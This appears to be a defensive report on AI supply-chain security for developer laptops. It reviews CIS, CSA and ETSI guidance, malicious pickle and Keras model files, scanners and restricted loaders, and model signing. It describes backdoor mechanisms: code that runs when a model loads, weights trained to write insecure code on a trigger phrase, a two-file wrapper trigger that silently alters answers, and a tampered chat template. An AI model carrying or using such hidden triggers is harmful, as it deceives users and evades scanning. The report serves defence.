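CIS also recommends, in its MCP guidance, logging identifiers instead of sensitive content. In its guidance on models, it warns that prompts, outputs and logs often contain confidential information, and asks for access controls, encryption and strict rules on deletion. These precautions are sensible because a complete record of a developer's conversations with an agent would be valuable to an attacker.

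Logging only identifiers makes a prompt injection harder to investigate. The log could show that the agent opened a web page and then sent a file to an unknown address, but it wouldn't include the sentence on the page that made the agent do so. A company could follow CIS's advice and still keep the full text separately for a short time, with access limited to a few people. It would have to decide how much text to keep and for how long.

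### What CIS advises about user devices

CIS distinguishes between models hosted on the endpoint, on the enterprise's own systems and with an online provider. Its examples of endpoint hosting are local notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code), desktop clients and models that run on the device. For agents, CIS separates runtimes (the software that runs the agent) managed by a provider or by the enterprise from local or embedded ones. Whoever owns the runtime controls the agent's memory, logs and tool connections.

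An employer whose coding agent runs on the laptop but uses a model on the vendor's servers has to combine the advice on local runtimes with the advice on hosted models. It also can't assume that the agent's local logs are reliable, because an attacker who hijacks an agent with the user's permissions may be able to edit any log the user can edit. The employer therefore needs to send copies of the logs elsewhere promptly.

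CIS also says that in MCP, a request from a model is never an authorisation decision. The server or a gateway (a checkpoint between agents and servers) must check each request against fixed rules. A company can do this centrally for servers that agents reach over the network. On a laptop, however, an agent often starts an MCP server as a local program and exchanges text with it directly, a method called stdio. That exchange doesn't pass through a network gateway, so the server or something else on the laptop has to enforce the rules.

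This affects how much weight to give the co-authors' products. Sander, a field technology chief at Astrix, says the company was the principal author of the guides on models and agents and contributed to the MCP guide. Astrix specialises in securing agents and their credentials. Cequence sells an AI gateway, and Dasher, its vice president of marketing, presents it as the way to carry out the MCP guide. He writes that the gateway "eliminates" the risk from rogue MCP servers because it offers agents only approved ones. That can be true only of agents that go through the gateway, and a developer who adds a local server to her own settings may bypass it.

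The vendors' interest is more likely to have affected what the guides emphasize than whether they are correct. Least privilege, inventories and logs are standard advice, and a company can begin all three with tools it already has. It should be more careful about assuming it needs a new product for each layer.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) is much larger. At its release in July 2025, it had 243 controls in 18 domains. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 controls, also in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). It comes with a questionnaire of 320 questions that a company can use to assess itself or a supplier.

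The matrix includes everything in CSA's older Cloud Controls Matrix. According to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), CSA renamed one of the old domains and added a new one, Model Security, with 13 controls for tasks such as protecting weights and preventing tampering. CSA labels each control as specific to AI, specific to the cloud or relevant to both, according to its *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*.

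CSA also assigns responsibility for each control among five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider, cloud service provider and AI customer. Model providers develop, train and distribute models, including fine-tuned ones (existing models that someone has trained further). An employer that buys a coding agent is an AI customer. It can use the matrix to separate its own duties from the vendor's and then send the vendor the relevant questions.

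The split works less well for a model that a developer downloads from a volunteer. The volunteer is nominally the model provider, responsible for the provider's share of the controls, but has no contract with the employer and may never answer a questionnaire. The employer therefore has to do the work itself or accept the risk. If the employer fine-tunes the downloaded model and sends the result to its staff's laptops, it also starts to do what CSA describes as a model provider's job.

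Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* lists Universal Endpoint Management as one of the 18 domains. Despite the name, there is little sign that the domain contains rules for AI on laptops. CSA neither renamed nor added this domain, so it comes from the cloud catalogue. Bregkou groups endpoint controls with physical security, human resources and business continuity as "enterprise-infrastructure controls". She also compares the matrix with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and names five AI-specific controls that AIUC-1 lacks, none of which is an endpoint control.

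This evidence is indirect. CSA has added AI-specific controls, including one on prompt injection, to other domains that it took from the cloud catalogue, so it may have done the same for endpoints. An employer can check by filtering the endpoint domain by control type in CSA's spreadsheet. Some of the most relevant controls for laptops are elsewhere in the matrix. MDS-13 covers the safe storage format of models, and STA-09 covers a bill of materials for services.

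### ETSI's baseline requirements

In April 2025, a month after reporting that the existing controls apply to AI unchanged, ETSI published TS 104 223, a technical specification with requirements written specifically for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes 13 principles divided into 72 items that an organisation can track.

ETSI then turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which it adopted on 8 December 2025 and announced in January (ETSI, 2026). The standard's history lists TS 104 223 as the first version, so an employer should now use the EN. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's standards body, EVS, adopted it early, and its catalogue lists the Estonian version,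 *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as valid since 31 December 2025. EVS lists no directive or regulation connected to it, and adoption as a national standard doesn't by itself make it compulsory.

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It gives most of the duties to developers, who create or adapt AI, and system operators, who deploy it in their own infrastructure. An employer that supplies AI to its staff is a system operator, and the staff are end-users. The principle on supply chains has four main provisions:

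- Developers and operators must follow secure supply chain processes when they develop models and systems.
- An operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model or component must be able to justify this in writing. It must also assess the risk, add safeguards and share the documentation with users.
- Developers and operators must repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use.
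- Operators must tell users about a model update before it happens.

Other ETSI principles require developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they release. Anyone who uses an external component must first assess its AI-specific risks. ETSI doesn't define "component", but the term seems to include editor extensions and MCP servers. Operators must also keep an inventory that shows how their assets depend on each other.

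The written justification is a good idea for downloaded models. A company can still use a model with poor documentation, but someone has to explain why the company needs it. Repeating the evaluations is more demanding. The standard itself doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough, so a company that runs a thorough security test and one that tries a few prompts could both claim to have complied.

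ETSI expects hashes to let others verify that a component is authentic. But an attacker who can replace both the model and the hash on a download page can make them match. The user needs to get the hash from a source the attacker doesn't control, or the publisher needs to sign the hash.

ETSI requires operators to warn users before a model changes ("shall"), but only recommends that developers help operators respond to changes ("should"), for example with preview access and versioned interfaces. If a vendor changes a hosted model without notice, an employer acting as operator can't give its staff the required warning.

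The ETSI standard has no provision on laptops or other user devices. It also defines roles on the assumption that an organisation deploys AI and its employees use it. When a developer downloads a model herself, she is both its end-user and its deployer, and her employer becomes a system operator, possibly without knowing it. ETSI refers organisations to a separate document, TS 104 216, for guidance on checking an AI system against the standard.

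### What the published coverage figures measure

CSA and Microsoft have both published figures for how well one set of controls covers another. Neither counted AI threats. Bregkou gives CSA's results for five other frameworks, measured against the 247 controls in its own matrix:

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, Germany's criteria for AI cloud services | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
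| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST's AI risk framework and generative AI profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

A full gap means that CSA has a control and the other framework has no equivalent. The method can't identify controls that CSA has missed. It also penalises a framework for leaving ordinary security to another document. Bregkou says that NIST's AI risk framework deliberately relies on SP 800-53 for infrastructure.

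AIUC-1's results depend heavily on which controls are counted. Of its 104 full gaps, 97 are controls that it leaves to general security standards. Excluding those leaves 150 controls, raises the share with no gap from 28% to 47%, and reduces the full gaps to 7, or about 5%. CSA seems to have made a similar allowance in its ratings, because it calls AIUC-1's alignment "High" and the EU AI Act's "Moderate", although AIUC-1 has more full gaps.

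The 85% figure for the German criteria should also be interpreted cautiously. Both catalogues extend cloud security controls to AI, so they would be expected to agree, and they could have the same gaps.

Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* measures how fully a Microsoft toolkit for governing agents implements the CIS safeguards. Microsoft counted 42 relevant safeguards and found that the toolkit fully addresses 28 (67%), partly addresses 10 and doesn't address 4. These results depend on which safeguards Microsoft considered relevant, and Microsoft must have left many out, because the first four of the 18 CIS controls alone contain 38.

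Microsoft is also generous in what it counts as full coverage. Safeguard 1.1 requires an inventory of devices, including each machine's name, owner and hardware address. Microsoft marks it as fully addressed because the toolkit scans processes, configuration files and code repositories for unregistered agents. The scan is useful and fits the safeguard as applied to AI, but a company with only this scan would have no list of its laptops.

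A direct measure of threat coverage would start with a list of attacks, such as the index of agent attacks in NIST's November draft. Assessors would then decide whether each control, as written, would prevent, detect or limit each attack on a given kind of device. They would have to report these three effects separately, because least privilege limits the damage from almost any attack on an agent. If limiting damage counted as coverage, nearly every catalogue would score well, including those with no AI controls.

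## Model files that run code when they are loaded

When a developer loads a downloaded model, a program on her laptop reads the file and rebuilds the model in memory, a step known as deserialisation. Some file formats hold only numbers, but others also hold instructions about which functions to run during this step. Whoever wrote such a file can therefore run commands on the laptop with the developer's permissions before she types a prompt.

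### How pickle rebuilds a model

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. It is also the default format for weights in PyTorch, the main framework for developing models. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, explain that a pickle file is really a small program. Python runs it on a simple virtual machine that keeps its intermediate results on a stack, or pile. Plain values such as numbers go straight onto the stack. Rebuilding something more complex, such as a layer of a neural network, takes several steps:

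1. The machine reads the name of a function or class from the file and imports it from the Python software on the computer.
2. It reads the arguments for that function and puts them on the stack.
3. It calls the function and puts the result on the stack.
4. It may then set or change the new object's attributes.
5. When the program ends, Python takes whatever is on top of the stack as the finished model.

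The weakness is that the file's author chooses which function the machine calls when it loads the file. In an ordinary model, that function might rebuild a table of weights, but an attacker can choose one that runs operating system commands, and the machine will call it too.

Python's documentation warns that pickle "is not secure" and tells users to unpickle only data they trust. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, but the format is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. About 45% contained pickle files, and 21% offered their models only as pickle. People who adapt a model from a safer format sometimes add a pickle file of their training settings, which brings the risk back.

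### Configuration files and loading code

Replacing pickle with a plain data format doesn't help if the loader still runs functions named in the file. Keras, another framework, stores a complete model in an archive where a JSON file, which is structured text, describes the layers. Keras reads the names in that file, imports the matching Python classes and uses them to create the layers. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) shows that Keras checked these names too loosely. An attacker could put an ordinary system function where a layer should be, and Keras would call it during loading, even in "safe mode".

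Keras 3.9 limited imports to a set of trusted modules. Digregorio and colleagues got around the limit using functions inside Keras itself, and the developers tightened the checks again. In total, the researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library, each of which could let an attacker run code. The developers have fixed all six, so updating removes these vulnerabilities, but many people were still downloading 2023 versions of Keras after the first fix came out. Google's security team told the researchers that a truly safe mode wasn't really possible in Python, because "models are code".

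Some models also need Python code from their own repository. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code if the developer turns on `trust_remote_code`. PyTorch Hub loads models from GitHub by downloading a repository and running its loading code without scanning it. In both cases the developer is running a stranger's program, although it may look like just another setting needed to get a model working.

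### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file contains arrays of numbers and a description of each array's name, shape and position. The loader uses the description to copy the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure, partly because it has been independently audited. They also know of no dangerous operations in GGUF, a format designed for loading and running models quickly.

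The safetensors loader doesn't check anything outside the file, and weights are useless without code that defines the model's structure. The developer takes on little extra risk if she already has that code in a well-known library, but she is no safer than with pickle if she gets it from the same stranger as the weights. Publishers also often leave an old pickle copy next to the safetensors version, so a company that wants only safetensors has to make sure its software loads the right file.

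ONNX stores the whole model, but only as a combination of operations from a limited set. This makes it hard to hide arbitrary code in a model file, but it also means ONNX supports fewer models and little further training.

### Restricted loaders and PickleBall

A restricted loader accepts pickle files but refuses any function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6. It permits tensors (arrays of numbers), simple values, dictionaries and any types the user adds. According to the comments in PyTorch's *weights only unpickler*, the loader looks up each name in a fixed dictionary instead of importing whatever the file specifies.

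The list omits functions that many legitimate models need. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed something that PyTorch's loader forbids by default. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Users can add the missing functions to the list, if they can tell which are safe, or turn the restriction off. Some libraries turn it off for them. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so in its loading function.

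Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to write a better list for each library. They reasoned that a library's source code shows which parts a genuine model needs. PickleBall starts from the definition of the model's class, follows the types of its attributes, and produces a list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. It then replaces Python's normal pickle loader and enforces both lists. If a file imports something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This lets a model load when the unlisted part is a leftover from training.

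The PickleBall evaluation used 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%) and stopped every malicious payload. PyTorch's restricted loader also stopped every payload but loaded only 157 benign models (62.3%), so PickleBall's advantage is that people can use more models safely. Of PickleBall's 51 failures to load a benign model, 44 involved two versions of YOLO, an image recognition system, mostly because the model files used inconsistent names for the same code. In the median case, PickleBall added less than a millisecond to loading time.

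PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models should be treated with some caution, because none of the models seems to have been designed to get past a restricted loader. Earlier scanning research had found 82 of the 84 on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to get past scanners. PickleBall also doesn't prevent an attacker from combining permitted functions, which might do harm, although the researchers knew of no such attack. It is a research tool, and its users must know which class of model to expect. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before they could analyse it.

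### File scanners

A scanner reads a model file without loading it. Most scanners look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, whereas a restricted loader allows only functions on an approved list. Hugging Face scans every file with the antivirus engine ClamAV at each commit, according to its *Malware Scanning*. It also lists the imports in each pickle file, according to its *Pickle Scanning*. Hugging Face publishes scan results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog as well.

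Few users can tell from a list of imports whether a model is safe to load. When Hugging Face marked some imports in a popular flair model as suspicious, Kellas and colleagues had to read flair's source code to find out that they were harmless. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious, so the presence of code doesn't prove that a model is unsafe.

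Scanners let through functions that nobody has listed as dangerous and formats they can't read. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test attacks for the six vulnerabilities they had found. No scanner on the site supported Skops, and Hugging Face labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe". Harmless Keras models with a custom layer were labelled "Unsafe". Other research has shown that attackers can deliberately evade scanners.

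A "Safe" label based on no real check is worse than no label if people rely on it, and people do seem to rely on these labels. In a small survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said using a hub with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable.

### Running the load in isolation

A company can also load an unknown model on a virtual machine that has no passwords or company files. Isolation limits what any hidden code can reach, but it doesn't check the file, and the code will run again if a developer later loads the same file on her laptop. Isolation is therefore more useful if someone records what the model does on the virtual machine, or if only a safetensors copy of the weights leaves it.

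Two teams automated the recording in 2026. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, June 2026) presented RE-MOAT. The team observed that a framework takes much the same few actions whenever it loads a model, so they listed those actions and treated anything else as suspicious. For example, a model that contacts a server while loading from a local file would trigger an alert. RE-MOAT flagged 23 of the 77,974 Hugging Face models they loaded, and the team confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. This shows that RE-MOAT raises few false alarms, but not how many malicious models it missed, because the team didn't inspect the other models in the same way.

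*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) lists bad behaviour instead. Its tool, ModelShield, loads a model, gives it made-up input and checks the requests it makes to the operating system against 195 patterns. Reading a password file isn't enough to match a pattern, but reading it and then sending the contents elsewhere is.

In November, Ali and Case reported running 145,000 models that people had uploaded to three hubs over six weeks in the spring. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. The scanner ModelScan detected 29% of them, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. One was disguised as a version of the language model Qwen2 and gave the attacker a command line on the victim's computer. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days. Its main file was about 10 kilobytes, while the real weights would have taken about 300 megabytes.

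These percentages are biased in ModelShield's favor, because the 41 models are the ones it found. In a more informative check of 10,000 of the models, the scanners together flagged 565, of which only eight proved to be malicious, so a security team using them would have had to dismiss 557 false alarms. ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious models and missed three. Ali and Case recommend using both methods.

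Ali and Case also ran ModelShield and several scanners on the PickleBall collection. The table also includes the results that Kellas and colleagues reported for the restricted loaders.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Benign models blocked or flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Approved list during loading | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Approved list for each library | 84 | 51 |
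| ModelAudit | File scan | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | File scan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | File scan | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | Running the model | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield's low score depends partly on what counts as malicious. Of the 37 models it missed, 23 ran only harmless code, such as printing a message. RE-MOAT missed 21 under the original labels and none after its developers relabelled similar cases as benign. Relabelling is reasonable if the aim is to catch files that do damage. But a company may want to forbid any model that runs unexpected code, because an author who can make a file print a message could have made it do something worse. A restricted loader would refuse to load such a model.

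Both tools run on Linux, which matters for a company with Windows laptops because ModelShield missed four models whose code was written for Windows. More generally, running a model shows only what it does during the test, so code that needs other software or conditions can go undetected. The median ModelShield test took about 12 seconds, which would suit a central checkpoint that examines each model once, before anyone in the company can download it.

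### How flagged models spread

A warning on a model's page does little good if developers' software fetches the model automatically. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories. The models had also spread into 185 software packages and 419 fine-tuned versions. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of text, appeared in 449 repositories and had 24 fine-tuned versions, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

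A flagged model is not necessarily malicious. Protect AI's ModelScan wrongly flagged 16 benign models in the PickleBall collection, and the most widely referenced model in the study was one of Hugging Face's own test files. The numbers are better evidence of how widely a malicious model could spread than of how many are already in use.

Nguyen and colleagues also analysed how 817 of the projects used the models. None of the recurring patterns they found included code that verified a model's origin or made it safe before loading. In 533 places, a project loaded a model flagged for a deserialisation problem in a way that could trigger that problem. The loading function had no suitable safeguard in 272 of these places, and the developer had left out a safeguard or switched it off in the other 261. Projects turned on `trust_remote_code` in another 48 places.

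The figure of 261 may overstate the current danger. It includes code that calls PyTorch's loader without specifying the restricted mode. Such calls were risky in older versions but have been safe by default since version 2.6. Whether a project with this code is exposed depends on the version of PyTorch on the developer's laptop, so an up-to-date software inventory would help a company find the projects that are still at risk.

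### Which controls apply, and what antivirus reads

NIST's control on malicious code protection, SI-3, clearly covers malicious pickle files. It requires tools that detect malicious code, and scans of files from outside sources when users download, open or run them. But a company can meet SI-3 with ordinary antivirus software, and the control doesn't require that software to parse model formats.

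The limited evidence on antivirus is discouraging. ClamAV, a general-purpose engine, reported "No issue" for every malicious file in a 2025 test by Digregorio and colleagues. Cisco has since announced an updated ClamAV engine with detection designed for Hugging Face's files, including AI models. Antivirus can be built to read model formats, but the product on a company's laptops may not do so yet, and ClamAV's results may not apply to other engines. A company should ask its vendor which model formats the product opens, and test it with a harmless pickle file that calls a forbidden function.

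EDR is more likely to detect the code's effects, such as a command shell started by Python, but by then the code is already running. The alert may also be hard to interpret, because developers' own Python programs legitimately start shells and general monitoring tools aren't designed to detect when a model is loading.

CM-7, on least functionality, could prevent more of these attacks. Few people who use a model need it to call arbitrary functions, so a company can treat this ability as unnecessary and remove it. The company would accept only safetensors or GGUF where possible, require the restricted loader for pickle, and ban `trust_remote_code` except for repositories it has reviewed. The Cloud Security Alliance's control on safe storage formats, MDS-13, supports the same policy. The allowlisting enhancement, CM-7(5), gives only limited protection here because a pickle program runs inside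 the Python interpreter, which the allowlist would normally permit.

A policy like this is hard to enforce on a laptop whose user writes her own code, because she can change a loading option in one line. Some companies already distribute models through an internal mirror. Blocking pickle files there, along with direct downloads from public hubs, would be more reliable than depending on each developer's settings.

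SC-18, NIST's control on mobile code, may also apply, because a malicious pickle file arrives over a network and runs without a separate installation. Assessors probably think of scripts in web pages and documents when they apply it, so a company that wants SC-18 to cover models should name them in its policy.

### Harmful behaviour in the weights

All these defences look for code that attacks the computer. They don't address harmful behaviour trained into the weights, as with the model that writes insecure code when given a certain phrase. The PickleBall paper excludes manipulated weights from the threats it addresses, and the RE-MOAT paper excludes attacks on a model's predictions.

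Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes any code but copies the weights unchanged, so any harmful behaviour trained into the model remains. Running the model in isolation doesn't help much either, because the operating system can't detect anything abnormal when a model writes insecure code.

The word "backdoor" can obscure the difference between hidden changes to a model's architecture and harmful behavior trained into its weights. Protect AI uses it for changes to the architecture, meaning the calculations the model performs, that alter the output when a trigger appears. A scanner may be able to find an unusual calculation because the file describes it explicitly. The weights contain no comparable description, so a clean scan is not evidence that nobody tampered with the model's training.

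Malicious code can act as soon as the model loads, whereas malicious weights do nothing until someone uses the model. The damage from malicious weights depends on what happens to the output. A person may spot a bad suggestion in a chat window, but an agent might run it as a command.

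## Signing models and recording their origin and contents

An employer's trust in a model's weights depends largely on who made them and whether anyone has changed them since. A publisher can sign the model so that users can check both. It can also sign records of how it trained the model and what the model is made of. NIST has general controls for provenance (SR-04) and unauthorised changes (SI-07), but the detailed methods for AI have come from industry groups.

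The most widely used signing method comes from the AI/ML working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that develops security tools for open-source software. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the group's signing tool in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. A couple of months later, the group published the format as a separate specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that developers could write compatible tools in languages other than Python.

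### How model signing works

A downloaded model is usually a folder of several files. OMS treats the folder as one unit, according to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Signing and checking it takes six steps:

1. The publisher's signing tool computes a hash of every file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
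4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file that accompanies the model, whose own files don't change.
5. On the user's computer, a verifying tool checks the signature and confirms that it belongs to the expected signer.
6. The tool hashes the user's copy of each file and compares the results with the manifest. If any hash differs, it rejects the model.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project that writes security guidance, recommends OMS. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains why one signature should cover the whole list. If a publisher signed each file separately, users would have to fetch and check many signatures, and they could end up with files from different versions of the model. For example, an attacker could combine new weights with an old configuration that had a known flaw, and every signature would still be valid.

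Listing a separate hash for each file also lets a computer hash several files at once. Users can check only the files they need, which helps when a publisher offers the same model in both safetensors and pickle formats.

With traditional signing, the publisher must keep its private key secret for as long as people rely on it, because anyone who steals it can sign malicious models in the publisher's name. OMS supports ordinary keys and company certificates, but the working group recommends Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, which avoids long-lived keys.

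With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an existing account through an identity provider. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new key, and the signing tool uses the key to sign the manifest. Sigstore also records the signing in a log, which users' tools check when they verify the model. With this method, which OpenSSF calls "keyless" signing, the signer doesn't have to look after the key.

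### An example with one altered file

Suppose a laboratory signs a small model made up of three files: the weights, the configuration and a chat template, which arranges the user's messages into the text that the model receives. Someone later gains access to the download site and adds a line to the template instructing the model to recommend a particular software package. A developer then downloads the folder and checks it. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

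| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the developer's copy | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 4f1c… | 4f1c… | Yes |
| config.json | a07e… | a07e… | Yes |
| chat_template.jinja | 92bd… | e316… | No |

The signature on the manifest is still valid because the attacker didn't change the manifest. The tool rejects the model anyway because the template no longer matches its hash.

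The attacker could put the new hash, e316, into the manifest, but then the laboratory's signature would no longer match. He could also sign the altered manifest with his own account, which would produce a valid signature from the wrong person. The developer therefore tells the tool whose signature she expects. For a Sigstore signature, she gives both the signer's identity and the identity provider.

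The attacker's easiest option is to delete the signature file. The developer then has an unsigned model, which looks like most other models on the internet. She is protected only if she knows that this laboratory always signs, or if her employer refuses unsigned models.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with control of a particular key or account signed the manifest, and that the files it lists haven't changed since. It doesn't show that the model is safe. A publisher can sign a pickle file that runs commands, or a model trained to write insecure code, and either will pass the check. According to CoSAI, a signature also doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

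A signature also doesn't show that the signer is honest or is the party the user has in mind. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the working group, said on the OpenSSF podcast in July 2026 that several accounts on Hugging Face offered versions of Meta's Llama models. One account was Meta's own, and others belonged to security researchers who wanted to show that a familiar name isn't enough. The owner of any of these accounts could sign the models they upload, so a user who accepts every valid signature gains very little.

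The time of signing also matters. Maruseac also mentioned interns who had sabotaged other interns' training runs. If an insider alters a model before the company signs it, the signature will protect the altered version. CoSAI therefore advises publishers to sign a model as soon as they create it, and says that a second attestation at publication is worthwhile. These steps may not help if attackers control the signing machine. The group behind Dustmaker stole publishing credentials from build machines, and malicious code on such a machine might be able to sign a model as the publisher.

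Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model only for users who require a signature from an identity they already know, and who check it themselves instead of relying on a badge on the hub's page. The hub can still remove the signature or offer a similar model signed by someone else, so CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk is too strong.

### Signing only some of the files

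A signature protects only the files in the manifest. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied what can happen when a publisher signs the weights but leaves out the wrappers and metadata files. Wrappers are the templates and scripts that build the prompt and format the answer, and they read their settings from the metadata files.

In one attack, someone takes a harmless model, changes its wrapper and metadata, and uploads it for others to reuse. The wrapper contains a hidden marker. Whenever the model answers, the wrapper compares the marker with one code in the metadata and the wrapper's own hash with another. If both match, it changes the answer before the user sees it. Splitting the trigger between two files makes the attack hard to detect with a scanner that examines one file at a time.

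The changes in the experiments were harmless, such as adding a banner above the answer. Arif and colleagues point out that a wrapper could also reword disclaimers or reorder recommendations and sources.

In the main test of five models, the altered behaviour appeared in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence, and in 75% to 82% when the signature covered the model but not the wrapper or metadata. With the same partial signing, it appeared in 73% to 81% of cases on ten further models.

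A check on the weights can't stop a wrapper that the signature doesn't cover, and the trigger worked every time its two conditions were met, so the lower figures don't show that partial signing gives some protection. Arif and colleagues attribute results below 100% to how answers were displayed, parsed or filtered, which gives no reason to think that signing the weights would make a difference. The mechanism, which applies to any unsigned file that can change the output, is more informative than the percentages.

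The full attack also requires someone to supply a secret key on the computer where the wrapper runs, for instance in an environment variable. An attacker who can supply the key already has some access to that computer. A wrapper with an ordinary visible trigger needs no key, but scanners find it more easily.

Arif and colleagues conclude that signing the whole bundle, and checking the signature when the model runs, prevents the attack "by construction". This conclusion rests more on logic than on testing, and it is correct if an outsider changes files that an honest publisher has signed. But in their scenario the attacker also uploads the bundle and could sign all of it. The user would again have to require the original publisher's signature.

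OMS is well suited to signing a whole bundle because it treats a model as a collection of files in a folder. Gaps in signing are more likely to come from files that people add later. For example, a developer may combine signed weights from a laboratory with a wrapper from an example on GitHub, leaving a bundle that no one has signed as a whole. If the company plans to use that bundle, it should review and sign the finished version.

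### The time it takes to check a large model

To check a signature, the computer has to read and hash every byte of the model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) timed the hashing of GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion parameters and a size of about 8.6 gigabytes. It took up to 26 seconds on a workstation's main processor, depending on the algorithm. At the slowest rate, a 40-gigabyte model would take about two minutes. A developer could easily accept that wait after a download, but might turn the check off if it ran every time she loaded the model.

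Sentry is a research tool that moves hashing to the graphics processor (GPU). Ordinary hashing goes through the data in order, so it can't make much use of a GPU's thousands of small processing units. Sentry divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes them at the same time. It then builds a Merkle tree by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one hash is left.

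With its fastest method, Sentry was 11 to 269 times as fast as the main processor. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, with the SHA-3 hash algorithm. With SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions for, Sentry was at most about 30 times as fast on the same graphics card. Sentry works only on NVIDIA GPUs, so many managed laptops couldn't use it.

Unlike OMS, Sentry hashes the parameters once they are in the GPU's memory, so it can detect changes made on the disk after the download. But if the parameters came from a pickle file, malicious code in the file could already have run. A hash of the parameters also wouldn't reveal a changed chat template. Sentry is therefore better as an addition to checking the files before loading than as a replacement.

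There are simpler ways to save time. CoSAI suggests hashing parts of very large files separately. On the OpenSSF podcast, Maruseac described users who check a model once, put it in storage that nobody can alter, and trust that storage from then on. This approach would suit a company's internal mirror better than a folder on a laptop, where the developer and any program she runs can usually change the files.

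### Attestations about training and release

An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact. The OMS manifest is a simple one, in which the publisher states the hash of each file. CoSAI describes three kinds of claim that a signer can make about a model:

| Claim | What the signer states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model has this hash | The laboratory released exactly these files |
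| Provenance | A given process made the model from given inputs | The laboratory fine-tuned model A on dataset B |
| Property | The model has some other characteristic | The model reached a certain score on a security test |

A user decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature and accepts the signed claim if the signature is valid. If the claim turns out to be false, the signature is evidence of who made it, and the user can stop trusting that signer.

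Software developers already use attestations for ordinary programs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of specifications for building software securely and recording how it was built. Its records use in-toto, a common format for statements about software, and so does OMS. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, ralphbean points out that model signatures, SLSA records and bills of materials could therefore share one format.

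CoSAI suggests that organisations adopt signing in three stages. In the first, they sign each model as a plain set of files. In the second, they link each model to the ones it came from. An employer that fine-tuned a downloaded model would name the original in its signed record, so that it could find every affected model if the original turned out to have a problem. In the third stage, they add structured records of training and testing, and software checks these against the organisation's policy before anyone can use the model.

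*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a checkpoint that allows, quarantines or blocks a model based on evidence about it. The evidence consists of training claims, such as the versions of the data and code, and release claims, such as the file format, scan results and the permissions the model needs.

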